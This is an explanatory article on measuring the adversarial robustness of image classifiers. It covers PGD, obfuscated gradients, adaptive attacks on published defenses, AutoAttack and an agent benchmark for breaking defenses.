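# How the robust accuracy of image classifiers is measured: obfuscated gradients, adaptive attacks, AutoAttack and RobustBench

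## What robust accuracy means and why a measured figure is an upper bound

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues, and Battista Biggio and colleagues, showed that an attacker can make the network return a wrong label by changing an image so slightly that a person hardly notices. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Adversarial examples are a security problem wherever someone gains from a wrong label. They also show that machine vision differs from human vision, since people still recognize what is in the altered image easily.

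The usual score of a classifier is its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly under every change a specified attacker can make. This is hard to measure because it depends on the worst case, and random sampling, which works well for estimating averages, reveals little about worst cases. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker who searches for one may find it at once.

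### The threat model

A robust accuracy figure has meaning only with a stated threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. For robust accuracy, the attacker wants the classifier to give any wrong label.

The standard assumption is the white-box setting, in which the attacker has the network's architecture, its weights and a full description of any defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines the setting so that the attacker lacks only the random numbers that a randomized defense draws at test time. Cryptographers make a similar assumption. Under Kerckhoffs' principle, which dates from 1883, a design should remain secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except something small and replaceable, such as a key. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker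 can, so a model that withstands all white-box attacks also withstands all black-box attacks.

The limit on changes takes a little arithmetic. CIFAR-10, a standard dataset in this field, has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. Two measures of the distance between an original image x and an altered image x′ are common:

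- the ℓ∞ distance, the largest change to any single number: max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|
- the ℓ2 distance, the ordinary Euclidean distance: √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The attacker must keep the distance at or below a limit, ε. For CIFAR-10, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set ε at 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2.

An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets an attacker change every colour value at once, each up or down by as much as 8 of its 255 steps. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The ℓ2 limit instead restricts the combined change across all values. The attacker can move a single colour value by half its full range, or spread the change evenly and move all 3,072 values by about 2.3 steps each.

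Both limits are based on the assumption that a change this small never alters what the picture shows. The assumption is fair at 8/255, or about 0.03. Noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognizable, according to Carlini and colleagues, and at 0.5 the attacker can turn any picture into uniform grey. People also dispute whether real-world attackers would keep to such limits.

### A number with two bounds

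Write f for the classifier, (xᵢ, yᵢ) for the n test images and their correct labels, and Δ for the set of changes δ that the threat model allows. Then

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over δ in Δ of [ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

where the bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, one successful change is enough to lose the image. Making no change at all is also in Δ, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

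Checking every δ is infeasible, because even with whole-number colour values, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values under the 8/255 limit, which gives around 10^3,780 images. Other methods exploit the structure of the network. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass a positive input through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. For a fixed pattern of which units pass their input and which output zero, the network is linear and easy to check, but n units have up to 2ⁿ such patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, which means that no algorithm can do it efficiently in all cases unless P = NP. Their solver skips many of the patterns and handled aircraft collision-warning networks with 300 ReLU units, but image classifiers have far more units.

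Even approximating the size of the smallest adversarial change is hard. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves this for the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor of about ln n for a network of n neurons. These are worst-case theorems, so a particular network could be easier, but in practice exact methods have not scaled to the models people want to test.

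We can still bound robust accuracy. An attack tries some of the changes in Δ. If one of them produces a wrong label, the image is not robust, but if none does, the image may still not be robust, because a better attack might have succeeded. The images that survive the attack therefore include all the robust ones and possibly others, so their share is an upper bound on robust accuracy. In the formula, the attack takes the minimum over only part of Δ, which is never lower than the minimum over all of Δ.

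A certificate is a proof that no allowed change to a particular image alters its label. Certification methods fast enough to be useful fail on some images that are in fact robust, so the certified share is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If a method certifies 30% of the test images and the best attack leaves 50% correctly classified, the true figure is between 30% and 50%. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) described proofs and attacks as the two ways to evaluate a network's robustness and chose attacks because proofs were much harder to obtain. Croce and colleagues also chose attacks for RobustBench, because certified figures often fall far below the true value, especially when the network wasn't trained with certification in mind. A certificate also covers only the image it was computed for.

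### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the image to increase the loss, a smooth quantity that grows as the network becomes less sure of the correct label. PGD uses the loss because the predicted label stays the same until it suddenly flips, so it doesn't show which way to change the image. Under the ℓ∞ limit, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from the original image plus random noise within the limit.
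2. Run the network and compute the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights; here the weights stay fixed and the image moves.
4. Move every colour value by a fixed step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
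5. Project: bring any value that has left the allowed region back to the nearest allowed value.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. In symbols, with θ for the weights and Π for the projection,

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

With the same red value of 120, no starting noise and a step of 2, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128 if the gradient stays positive. The next step takes it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128.

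A single attack run can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss where the classifier still labels the image correctly. Evaluators therefore restart the attack from other random points and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starts for each of a handful of images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, though they granted that isolated maxima with higher loss could exist. Their evidence comes from their own networks, whose gradients were informative, so it does not carry over to a defense that makes gradients less useful to an attacker, a condition researchers later named obfuscated gradients.

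Poorly chosen PGD settings can also make a model look more robust than it is. Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of iterations to check that the attack does not improve. At 8/255 they expect white-box attacks to converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations, though they cite a case that needed a million. More iterations do not make up for a bad step size, however. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step tends to level off early at a mediocre loss, however long it runs.

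Adversarial training uses the same procedure as a defense. The developer attacks each batch of training images with PGD, then updates the weights so that the network labels the attacked images correctly. Formally, the developer chooses the weights θ to minimize the average of max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y). PGD carries out the inner maximization, and ordinary training carries out the outer minimization. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way at a limit of 8/255. It labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

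The model's accuracy was 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step instead of many small ones, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Only the attack changed between these measurements. All three figures are valid upper bounds on the model's robust accuracy, and the lowest is the most informative. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* later tested this defense with further attacks and could not refute the original claims, which supports them better than the 2017 figures alone.

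An upper bound can be very loose. According to Mądry and colleagues, an earlier paper by Uri Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy at a limit of 0.7 after testing with FGSM only. At that limit an attacker can make every image the same grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

### Combining several attacks

Evaluators usually run more than one attack, and they should count an image towards robust accuracy only if every attack fails on it. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 9,000 of 10,000 clean test images. Attack A succeeds on 4,000 of those, leaving 5,000, an estimate of 50%. Attack B succeeds on 3,800, leaving 5,200, or 52%. Both succeed on 3,500 images, A alone on another 500 and B alone on another 300, so at least one attack succeeds on 4,300. That leaves 4,700 images, so the figure to report is 47%, not the 50% from attack A alone.

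This follows from the definition of robust accuracy, which takes the worst case for each image and then averages, so an attacker may use a different method on each image. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, named this per-image method attack bundling and showed how misleading it can be to report only the best single attack. In his example, there are n attacks and n images, and each attack breaks a different image. The best single attack has an error rate of 1/n, which is close to zero when n is large, even though the attacks together break every image. (He gives a lower bound on the error rate, which is equivalent to an upper bound on accuracy.) The method assumes that the attacker can try several attacks and keep the one that works, which a white-box attacker can do on a private copy of the model. Carlini and colleagues also recommend per-image reporting, although they observe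 that the best single attack often comes very close to the combined figure. The 47% is still only an upper bound, since a third attack might break more images.

### Defenses that failed before 2018

Well before 2018, researchers had mistaken the failure of an attack for the strength of a defense. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, trained one network and then used its output probabilities as the labels for a second network of the same shape. In both rounds they divided the logits, the raw class scores, by a constant before converting them into probabilities, and at test time they dropped the division. The success rate of the attack they used fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation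 is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, traced the effect to the size of the logits, which had grown from an average of 5.8 to 482 when the constant was 100. Logits that large distorted the attack's choice of pixels and made gradients taken through the output probabilities vanish. Carlini and Wagner restored the division when computing gradients, made two minor changes, and got the network to classify 96.4% of MNIST images as a wrong digit of their choosing. The new attacks in their longer paper, published at a conference in 2017, succeeded on every image they tried from both datasets.

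Other groups had meanwhile stopped trying to label adversarial images correctly and tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods from seven papers. Six did markedly worse than believed even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. One of these caught 99% of simple attacks but 81% of stronger ones, while raising a false alarm on 28% of ordinary images. All ten failed against an attacker who knew the detector and wrote a loss function to fool both it and the classifier. The best method ran the network many times with random units switched off and flagged images on which the answers disagreed. Evading it on CIFAR-10 took about five times as much change to the image, though still too little to see, and Carlini and Wagner considered it the only method they had not completely broken.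 Their first tailored attack left it catching 60% of adversarial images. They then rewrote the loss function to average over many random versions of the network, and the new attack evaded the detector 98% of the time.

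## Attacks built for one defense, from 2018

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, using knowledge of how it works. Carlini and Wagner used such attacks against detectors in 2017. A year later, they and Anish Athalye published *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which tested nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and presented as robust to white-box attacks. They left out two defenses with mathematical guarantees and one meant only for black-box attackers. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The three researchers broke six of these completely and one partly, always within the threat model chosen in the defense's own paper. They hadn't picked the nine for looking weak, so the problem was probably common at the time.

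### Three kinds of obfuscated gradients

A gradient is shattered when it is missing or wrong, often because the defense contains a step with jumps in it. Thermometer encoding, one of the nine defenses, has such a step because it replaces each colour value with a row of digits, 1 for every threshold the value exceeds and 0 for the rest. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero. At a threshold, a digit jumps and there is no gradient. The designers tested the encoding with a version of PGD adapted to such digits. On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031 (in effect 8/255), they reported 50% accuracy for the encoding alone and 80% with adversarial training.

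Athalye and colleagues got around the jumps with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the network to get the loss, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the image. BPDA runs the real defense in the forward pass but replaces the step that jumps with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. For thermometer encoding, the approximation for each digit is a ramp that starts rising once the colour value passes the threshold. The attack cut accuracy from 50% to 0% for the encoding alone, and from 80% to 30% for the encoding with adversarial training. Adversarial training without the encoding keeps 47%, so the encoding had made the network weaker. The network had trained on images from a weak attack and never learned to resist a stronger one.

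Many defenses clean up the image before classifying it, using some function g that changes the image only slightly. Because g(x) ≈ x, the stand-in can simply be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇ᵤ f(u), evaluated at u = g(x)

Each step is then slightly inaccurate, so the attack often needs more iterations. The forward pass must still use the real defense. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both passes, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another.

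Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices at test time. One of the nine defenses resized each image to a random size and placed it at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame padded with zeros, which allowed 12,528 combinations of size and position. A gradient computed for one combination may be useless for the next. The designers had tried an attack on a small, fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as "computationally impossible".

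Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye had helped develop for another purpose, makes that attack affordable. The attacker aims at the average output over all random transformations t, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇ₓ E[ f(t(x)) ] = E[ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

A few fresh random draws at each step are enough to estimate the average gradient. With EOT, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if the classifier mislabeled the image in all ten random runs.

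Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defense feeds its output back into itself many times. Defense-GAN, tested on MNIST, uses a generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers z into a picture of a digit. Given an image, the defense searches step by step for the z whose picture is closest to it and classifies that picture instead. Computing a gradient through all the steps of this search is like computing one through an extremely deep network, so the gradient can shrink to almost zero or grow extremely large.

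The remedy here is reparameterization, in which the attacker writes the image as x = G(z) and changes z instead of x. An ideal search would return such an image unchanged, so the attacker can skip the search and compute gradients through G and the classifier alone. Athalye and colleagues found generated images that were close to the original digit and misclassified, but Defense-GAN's imperfect search altered them enough that the attack failed. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on 45% of images, so Defense-GAN is the one defense they broke only partly. Reparameterization therefore has the least evidence behind it of the three techniques. BPDA also reduced the accuracy of PixelDefend, which relies on a similar idea, from 46% to 9%.

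| Defense | Dataset | What worked best | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 0% |
| Input transformations (such as JPEG compression) | ImageNet | BPDA and EOT | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | high-confidence adversarial images | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | EOT | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | EOT | 0% |
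| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | BPDA | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | BPDA | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ordinary gradient attacks | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | ordinary gradient attacks | 15% |

Readers can't rank the defenses from these rows, because the datasets and limits differ. Where a defense's designers had also combined it with adversarial training, the figure is for the defense alone.

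The last two rows are the defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients. One is the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The other, cascade adversarial training, trains a second network on adversarial images made against a first. Its designers tested it with a strong attack and reported only 16% accuracy at a limit of 0.015, where ordinary adversarial training keeps over 70%. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for either defense.

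### Warning signs

Some results should be impossible if the attacks are working properly. Athalye and colleagues listed five that point to obfuscated gradients:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, which has probably become stuck.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box attack.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
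- Random sampling, with 100,000 tries or more, finds adversarial images where the gradient attack found none.
- Raising the limit does not raise the success rate.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" warned that its list of signs of obfuscated gradients may not catch every case. The list would have caught thermometer encoding. Its designers reported 80% accuracy under their white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial images made on a different network.

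The signs remain useful, and they can appear in a network with no defense. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, attacked ordinary networks they had trained to tell filled from empty bubbles on scanned ballots. One of them, the small standard network ResNet-20, kept 16.6% accuracy under PGD at a limit of 255/255. At that limit an attacker can turn a filled bubble into an empty one, so accuracy should be zero. Under a refined version of PGD, accuracy rose with the limit, from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.4% at 255/255. A copy of the network trained on easier images had 100% accuracy at 255/255 under PGD but 0% under the single-step FGSM.

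The network assigned such high probabilities to its answers that numerical rounding turned many gradients into exact zeros. When Mahmood and colleagues switched to a loss computed directly from the logits, the first network's accuracy dropped to 0% at 4/255. They believe they are the first to report the effect in undefended networks.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, examined a defense that compresses and restores an image before passing it to a standard ImageNet classifier. The compression is meant to discard the attacker's changes. With a compression network called Hyperprior, accuracy was 78.7% on clean images and 78.8% under white-box PGD at 4/255. Adversarial images made on the classifier alone reduced it to 48.8%. This is the second warning sign, since the attacker did better with less information. Räber and colleagues also replaced Hyperprior's gradients with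 random numbers, and PGD did no worse, so the real gradients gave PGD no useful information. BPDA reduced accuracy to 10.9% with the identity function as the stand-in for Hyperprior, and to 0.98% with a second network trained to imitate Hyperprior.

Other compression networks in the study were more robust, especially those trained to restore realistic-looking images. CRDR, in its high-realism setting, went from 61.7% on clean images to 34.5% under the best attack at 4/255. Räber and colleagues conclude that realism itself protects the classifier and that gradient masking does not explain the result. Their longer runs support a weaker claim. Most of their attacks used only 10 iterations. On a subset of 5,000 images, CRDR's accuracy under white-box PGD was 36.1% after 10 iterations but 19.2% after 400. At 8/255 it fell to 6.5%. The high-realism setting was still more robust than the low-realism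 one, which kept 7.7% after 400 iterations at 4/255. But both made the loss about six times as uneven as it was for the bare classifier, which suggests some gradient masking in both. CRDR also lowered accuracy when placed in front of classifiers that were already robust.

### Defenses that had already faced adaptive attacks

Researchers quickly took up the advice to test defenses against adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They re-tested thirteen defenses from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, chosen to cover different ideas. The designers of almost all of them had tried adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen, leaving most no more robust than an undefended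 model. They contacted the designers beforehand, and all who replied acknowledged that the attacks worked. A common mistake among the designers was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to their own.

One of the thirteen defenses uses error-correcting codes. Each class gets a codeword of zeros and ones, a separate network predicts each digit, and the defense returns the class whose codeword is closest to the predictions. If an attacker flips a few digits, the rest should still identify the class. The designers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031.

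They also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a limit of 0.5, where no classifier can do better than the 10% expected from guessing. They took the decline in accuracy towards that limit as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, because accuracy should have reached zero. They found in the code that the networks' outputs passed through a function that squeezed them into the range from 0 to 1, then a logarithm, a conversion to probabilities and another logarithm. This sequence is very sensitive to rounding. They removed the squeezing function and the first logarithm, switched to a loss based on the logits, and got accuracy below 20%. They then aimed at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, and stopped as soon as any step succeeded. This reduced accuracy to less than 5%.

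Mixup Inference failed for a different reason. It averages the logits over 15 blends, each made of 60% the input and 40% another image. The designers applied it to a network already trained with a form of adversarial training, whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 42.5% without the blending. With the blending, they reported 63.4% under an attack that ignored the defense and about 57% under an adaptive one.

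The source code showed that the adaptive attack ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting images. Each run was ineffective, and averaging failed attacks usually doesn't produce a successful one. Tramèr and colleagues put the blending inside the attack, so that each step followed the gradient of the averaged logits. Fifty steps reduced accuracy to 43.9%, so blending had added at most 1.4 percentage points.

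Neither attack would have worked on the other defense. Averaging over random draws would not fix the rounding errors in the error-correcting code, which involves no randomness, and Mixup Inference has no unstable functions to remove. Other defenses among the thirteen needed different changes. The original attack on an ensemble of deliberately diverse networks, for example, had been badly tuned. Tripling its step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%, running it for 250 iterations brought accuracy to 10%, and repeated runs combined with a second kind of attack brought it to 0%.

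The detector in The Odds are Odd required an attack with a new goal. It adds random noise to an image and flags the image if the logits shift too much. It detects both PGD, which makes the network unusually confident in the wrong answer, and attacks that look for the smallest change, which stop at the boundary between two classes. The Odds are Odd had already tested PGD combined with EOT, with little success. Tramèr and colleagues picked an ordinary image of another class and minimized the distance between its logits and those of the altered image, so that the altered image's logits looked normal. With EOT added to this attack, the detector caught none of the adversarial images.

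All these attacks used tools that were already well known. They differed in which part of the defense they targeted and what they optimized, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate those choices.

### Slow, skilled work and attempts to automate it

If every defense needs its own attack, evaluation becomes slow and the result depends on the evaluator, who may stop early and publish too high an accuracy in good faith. For example, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a defense that looks at noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 61.8% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of attacks that needs no tuning, and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. Accuracy fell to 32.6% when they made the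 adversarial images on a copy of the network that combined its predictions by simple averaging, to 27.5% when they added EOT, and to 11.3% when they also used more steps, more random draws and a different loss.

The last attack used up to 40,000 gradient computations per image (400 steps with 100 random draws each), and Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 images at a time. Tramèr and colleagues likewise stopped trying to lower the Mixup Inference figure further because of the computation required.

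Defenses are also hard to compare when each attack is built for one defense. A second attack on the same defense, also by experts, left it with 13.8% accuracy instead of 11.3%. If two defenses have each faced a different attack, a gap of a few points between them may reflect only how much effort went into each attack.

Attackers also make mistakes. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found that a bug in the first version of the 2024 evaluation allowed changes ten times larger than the limit. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images to disk and use a separate program to check them against the original defense. This protects against false successes, since anyone can measure the change and run the classifier, but no similar check can show that a failed attack was good enough.

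A program can easily check whether an attack succeeded, so breaking defenses is a convenient test for AI agents. Carlini and Tramèr, who had written in 2020 that automation was impossible, helped build such a test. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents based on large language models a description of a defense and its code, and asked them to produce adversarial images that defeat it. From 612,495 research papers, the researchers selected 211 sufficiently different defenses with public code. They could get the code running for only 46 of these papers, mostly because of outdated software and missing instructions, so even a human evaluator often can't begin an attack. The benchmark has 51 implementations from those 46 papers and another 24 from a self-study course, which were rewritten to be easy to analyze.

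In the March 2025 preprint, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercise-style defenses but only 13% of the real ones, and the best agent on the real defenses broke 21%. In the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that their strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses. The newer Claude Opus 4 broke only slightly more of the exercises than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 79% against 75%, but more than twice as many of the real defenses, 30% against 13%. Performance on tidy exercises was therefore a poor guide to performance on real research code.

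These figures describe models available by mid-2025, not those of late 2026. Attacks on some of the defenses had already been published, so a model might have seen them in training, although giving agents the attack paper did not noticeably help them in the March tests. The benchmark also runs some defenses in simplified form or with poorly chosen settings, and breaking one of these versions does not prove that the original defense is broken. An agent's failure is even weaker evidence that a defense is robust, because the success rate is only 37%.

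## AutoAttack, 2020: a fixed set of attacks applied to about 50 models

In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with all settings fixed in advance. Anyone can run it on any classifier, which takes less work than designing a new attack for every defense. Most papers on defenses relied on PGD or something weaker, so Croce and Hein first examined why PGD fails. They attributed its failures to two common choices, the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

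### Auto-PGD

PGD crosses the allowed region quickly with a large step but overshoots the peaks of the loss, while with a small step it climbs steadily but may never get far from where it started. The best step size differs between networks, so an evaluator has to search for it. Auto-PGD starts with large steps and shortens them when progress stalls, so the user chooses only the number of iterations.

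The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. Each move also keeps some momentum from the previous one. If z is the point that an ordinary PGD step would reach, then

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + 0.75 (z − xᵗ) + 0.25 (xᵗ − xᵗ⁻¹) )

For example, say a pixel's red value was 120 in the original image, the limit is 8/255, and the last step moved the value from 118 to 120. If the gradient is positive, an ordinary step of 2ε, or 16, would take it to 136, which the projection cuts to 128. Auto-PGD moves it three quarters of the way from 120 to 128, which is 6, and adds a quarter of the previous move, which is 0.5, so the value becomes 126.5.

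In a run of 100 iterations, Auto-PGD reviews the step size at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At the first checkpoint, this means fewer than 17 out of 22.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then. This catches runs that are going round in circles.

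After halving the step size, the attack continues from the point with the highest loss so far. The checkpoints get closer together because the attack explores the region early in the run and refines the best point later. A longer run stretches the whole schedule, so its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. But the average gain was small, with Auto-PGD reducing accuracy to 54.0% and the best single PGD setting reducing it to 54.8%. Auto-PGD's main advantage is that users don't have to search for the best setting. It lost mostly on networks with masked gradients, where PGD did best with a fixed step of 2ε, which makes it behave more like a random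 search.

### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

Changing the loss made a larger difference. With the loss that Croce and Hein designed, Auto-PGD's average fell from 54.0% to 48.5%.

The trouble with cross-entropy shows in its gradient. Write zᵢ for the logits and pᵢ for the probabilities computed from them:

∇ₓ CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ

When the network gives the correct class y a probability p_y close to 1, both 1 − p_y and the other probabilities are close to zero, and so is the gradient. PGD under the ℓ∞ limit uses only the gradient's sign, so a small gradient does no harm unless rounding turns it into exact zeros, which have no sign. This happened in the ballot-reading networks of Mahmood and colleagues. Multiplying all of a network's logits by a constant greater than 1 can produce this state without making the network more robust, because it pushes the highest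 probability closer to 1 and changes none of the labels.

If three classes have logits of 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct, their probabilities are about 0.982, 0.018 and 0.0003, so the gradient is small but usable. Multiplying the logits by 30 gives 300, 180 and 60, and the second probability drops to about 10⁻⁵². Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, cannot represent positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores 0 for the two wrong classes and 1 for the correct one, which makes the cross-entropy gradient exactly zero.

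Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero for a published CIFAR-10 defense by Atzmon and colleagues. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

Croce and Hein's remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

z_π1 and z_π3 are the highest and third-highest logits. The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the others have 6 and 2, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 30, to 300, 180 and 60, leaves the loss at −0.5. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the image is classified correctly and becomes positive once it is misclassified. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because dividing by z_π1 − z_π2 would give −1 for every correctly classified image, leaving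 the attack no gradient to follow.

An older loss by Carlini and Wagner uses the lead without dividing it. On individual networks, it did up to 21 points worse than DLR and at most 5 points better.

AutoAttack uses a version of DLR that aims at one chosen wrong class t:

Targeted DLR(x, y) = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The denominator averages the third and fourth logits for a similar reason. If t were in third place, the simpler denominator would cancel the numerator. The attack runs once for each of nine targets, the wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet.

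Targeting particular classes can make an attack much stronger. Untargeted DLR with five random starts reduced the accuracy of one defense, a variant of adversarial training by Zhang and Xu, to 49.4%, while the targeted version reduced it to 37.5%.

### FAB and Square Attack

Both Auto-PGD attacks follow the gradient of a loss. Croce and Hein added two existing attacks that work differently and so tend to fail on different networks.

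The first is the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), from Croce and Hein (2019), *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*. Auto-PGD looks for any successful change within the limit, whereas FAB looks for the smallest change that alters the label. It treats the network as linear around the current image, so that the boundary between the correct class y and a rival class l becomes a flat surface at a distance of

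d = |z_l − z_y| / ‖∇ₓ z_l − ∇ₓ z_y‖

For an ℓ∞ limit, the norm in the denominator is the sum of the absolute values. If the correct class leads by 4 and this sum is 200, the boundary is about 4/200 = 0.02 away, or 5/255.

1. Project both the current image and the original image onto the boundary.
2. Move to a weighted mix of the two projections, going slightly past the boundary. Including the original keeps the total change small.
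3. If the label is now wrong, save the image if it is the closest one so far, then go a tenth of the way back towards the original and continue.

FAB has no step size to tune. Multiplying the logits by 30 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 30, so the attack takes the same path. In its original form, FAB computes the boundary for every rival class at each iteration, which takes too much computation with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version, again with nine classes.

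The other addition is a black-box attack that uses no gradients, so masking them cannot stop it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour in a stripe up or down by the full ε. It then picks a square at random, chooses a new shift of +ε or −ε for each colour inside it, and runs the network. If the correct class's lead has shrunk, it keeps the change, and otherwise it discards it. The squares get smaller during the attack, going from 29 pixels wide to 4 over 5,000 tries with AutoAttack's settings on CIFAR-10.

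Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted the forward and backward passes the full suite makes through a network for one image. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 200 passes, Auto-PGD with targeted DLR 1,800, FAB 2,727 and Square Attack 5,000, for a total of 9,727. The suite runs later attacks only on images that the earlier ones failed to break. The tailored attack on the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" defense used much more computation.

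### The evaluation

Croce and Hein ran the suite on 49 deterministic models from recent papers, 43 trained for ℓ∞ robustness and 6 for ℓ2. They used the original networks if these were public or the researchers provided them, and otherwise retrained the models with the published code. They attacked the whole test set, except on ImageNet, where they used 1,000 images.

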